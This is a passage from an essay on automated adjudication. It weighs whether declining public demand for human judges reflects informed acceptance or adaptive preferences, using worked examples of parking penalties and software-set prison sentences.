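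Legislators may eventually rewrite the law so that machines can apply it. Murder has traditionally required something like a "malignant heart", which no database records, so a legislature might redefine the crime using only facts that software can measure. A defendant would then have no reason to ask for a human to judge her motives, because they would no longer affect the verdict. Demand for human judgment would fall without anybody deciding that machines judge motives well.

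Jotwell uses football as an example. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but the referee uses it only as advice on possible penalties and sendings-off, where she has traditionally had room to consider what the players deserve. If fans come to expect every penalty decision to match the replay, they will think a referee who overlooks a harmless foul has made a mistake, though their grandparents might have called it good refereeing.

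If people stopped asking for these safeguards, it could be because they had learned something. Re and Solow-Niederman concede that people may respect human judges partly because nobody has ever offered them anything else, and that robes and long opinions can hide arbitrary or discriminatory decisions. Somebody who loses respect for judges after finding this out is better informed. But it would be a loss if people stopped valuing mercy only because they never saw a court show any. Asking people afterwards can't settle whether they had learned or lost something, because they would answer by their new standards, just as people today answer by the old ones.

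The prediction also assumes that machines favour uniform rules, which is less certain now than it was in 2019. In the five experiments in *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), some language models considered a rule's purpose as well as its wording when judging whether somebody had broken it, much as people do. But Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, found GPT-4o more rigid than human judges. They gave it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, whereas 31 US federal judges had done the opposite in an earlier experiment.

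These findings are compatible, since a model can identify a rule's purpose without making allowances for the person who broke it. Newer models may behave differently, and developers could presumably train a model to be more lenient. The balance between equity and uniformity would then depend partly on how a company trains its model.

### Sour grapes

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people adjust to what they can get, like those of the fable's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, he uses such preferences to criticise the view that a just society is one that satisfies people's wants. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them,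 so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their wants could not help anyone choose between policies.

LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes Elster's adaptive preferences as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. This differs from resignation, in which people still want something but have stopped asking for it. Bismillah Bee's neighbours in Telangana may still want a fair hearing but think it pointless to request one. In twenty years, they might sincerely say that they have no use for a hearing. The agency's records would show few requests in either case, but a poll would detect only resignation, because people whose preferences had adapted would say they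 didn't want a hearing.

The same suspicion applies to today's demand for human judges. Until recently people had no other kind, so they may have come to value what they had. We can't assume that present opinion is authentic and any future indifference is not.

An adapted preference isn't necessarily a bad one either. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are rational, and that whether one is good or bad depends on the person's own appraisal of it. A woman who used to demand a hearing over every parking ticket may be glad that she no longer cares. If she would still be glad after thinking about how her attitude changed, nobody else has much reason to override her preference.

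### A test for informed acceptance

One way to tell informed acceptance from resignation is to ask whether people would keep their view if they knew the error rates and had a real alternative. They need to know how often the software and officials each get decisions wrong, or they have to choose on first impressions. They also need access to a human review that is reasonably quick and has a record of correcting mistakes, because otherwise they can't act on those figures.

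An agency could test whether low demand for human review is genuine among people whose claims it has refused. Suppose 2 per cent of them normally request a review. The agency picks 4,000 refused claimants at random and divides them into four equal groups. One group gets the usual letter, another also gets the error rates, a third gets the offer of a quick review by an independent official, and the last gets both the error rates and the offer. If 3 per cent of the last group ask for a review, the low demand was probably genuine. If 25 per cent do, ignorance or obstacles had been holding people back, and comparing the middle two groups would help to show which. A small rise would be weak evidence, because some people might request a free review simply because it was offered.

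This test can detect ignorance and discouragement but is much less likely to detect a change in values. Someone who has only ever known codified justice might understand every figure and still not see why anybody would want a judge with discretion. Personal experience of human decisions would help, so an agency would have to keep some officials deciding cases. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest experiments that would expire unless lawmakers renewed them. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that such changes can become hard to undo. An agency that has dismissed its experienced officials can't quickly replace them if the public changes its mind.

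### What human review costs

Informed people might also decide against human review. Huq and Volokh would judge machines largely by their results. Some of the demand for human review could rest on wrong beliefs about those results, since people in Chen and colleagues' bail experiment expected the algorithm to be less accurate. If the software is more accurate, an agency that keeps human review to satisfy that belief may be making worse decisions. Chen and colleagues worry that people could suffer from "false consciousness", thinking a machine fair when it isn't, but people could make the same mistake about a judge.

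Human review also takes time. According to The Nation (2026), even easy cases get stuck in slow courts, and a builder who wins after two years may already have gone out of business. Chen and colleagues suggest that robot judges could let more people have their cases decided in public.

Human judges also make mistakes. Eric Posner described one experiment in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Their answers were inconsistent and they sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a program, trained only to imitate judges' bail decisions, that did better at reducing crime than the judges. It probably did so by following their usual pattern without being distracted by a vivid detail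 in a particular file.

Software would not perform better than people everywhere, and in the trial of the Public Safety Assessment the judges did better. But where software does perform better, people who know the figures could reasonably prefer a quicker and more accurate decision to a human check.

### A parking penalty

Crootof notes that cities already use automated systems to issue citations for minor traffic violations. Suppose a council's software issues 100,000 parking penalties of 70 pounds a year, and 1,000 of them are wrong. If officials spent ten minutes checking each penalty, they would need about 16,700 hours, which would cost about 333,000 pounds at 20 pounds an hour. If they caught half the mistakes, each correction would cost nearly 670 pounds.

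Now suppose the council drops that check but lets drivers appeal to a human. If 5,000 drivers appeal, including half of those with a wrong penalty, and each appeal takes half an hour, the appeals cost 50,000 pounds. Because drivers bring evidence, officials might correct 400 of the 500 wrong penalties appealed, at 125 pounds each. Each correction would still cost more than the penalty, but the appeals would also help the council notice a faulty camera or a missing road sign.

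If drivers knew these figures, they could sensibly give up the check on every penalty. Much of the public drives, so many of the people who accept the risk would also bear it, and the council can refund everyone if it later discovers a fault. Most cases also need little discretion. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) observes that we may want a decision-maker to follow rules most of the time and to consider other information in some cases. One such case is a driver who stopped on a yellow line because her passenger was having a heart attack, and she can explain this on appeal.

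Dropping the appeal as well would need more justification. Few drivers appeal now, but losing the discount for paying early puts some of them off. The council would first have to offer an appeal without that penalty and see whether appeals stayed rare.

### A prison sentence

Suppose instead that 80 per cent of the public say they are content to let software sentence robbers. The government could tell them how consistent the software is, how many prisoners reoffend, and whether Black and white defendants get similar sentences for similar crimes, but not how often a sentence is wrong, because people disagree about the right sentence. Their acceptance would therefore rest mainly on their values, which Re and Solow-Niederman expect the technology to change.

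There is still a serious argument for the software. The sympathy that influenced the federal judges looks like mercy when it helps a defendant, but another defendant may get a harsher result because she is awkward or unlikeable. A thoughtful person could sincerely prefer a court that treats both alike. Posner doubts that this consistency is enough. Studies have found that law students also apply the law rigidly, and he asks whether anyone would want them as judges. For cases that could go either way, he says, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

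Most people who answer such a poll will never face a prison sentence, and a year wrongly spent in prison can't be given back. If some groups have good reason to distrust the system, as Shelby argues, their objections shouldn't be lost in a national average. Asking defendants, and letting each one choose, would be the more relevant test. But a defendant has no real choice if she must wait in jail for months to see a judge when software could sentence her today.

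Even a free choice by the defendant might not settle the matter. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that judgment by equals is part of how citizens govern themselves, so a defendant can't give it up for everyone else. If a country rejected that view, provided prompt hearings before a judge, and found that nine defendants in ten preferred the software, the tenth would still have a strong claim to a judge. The country would have to keep enough practised judges to hear such cases properly.
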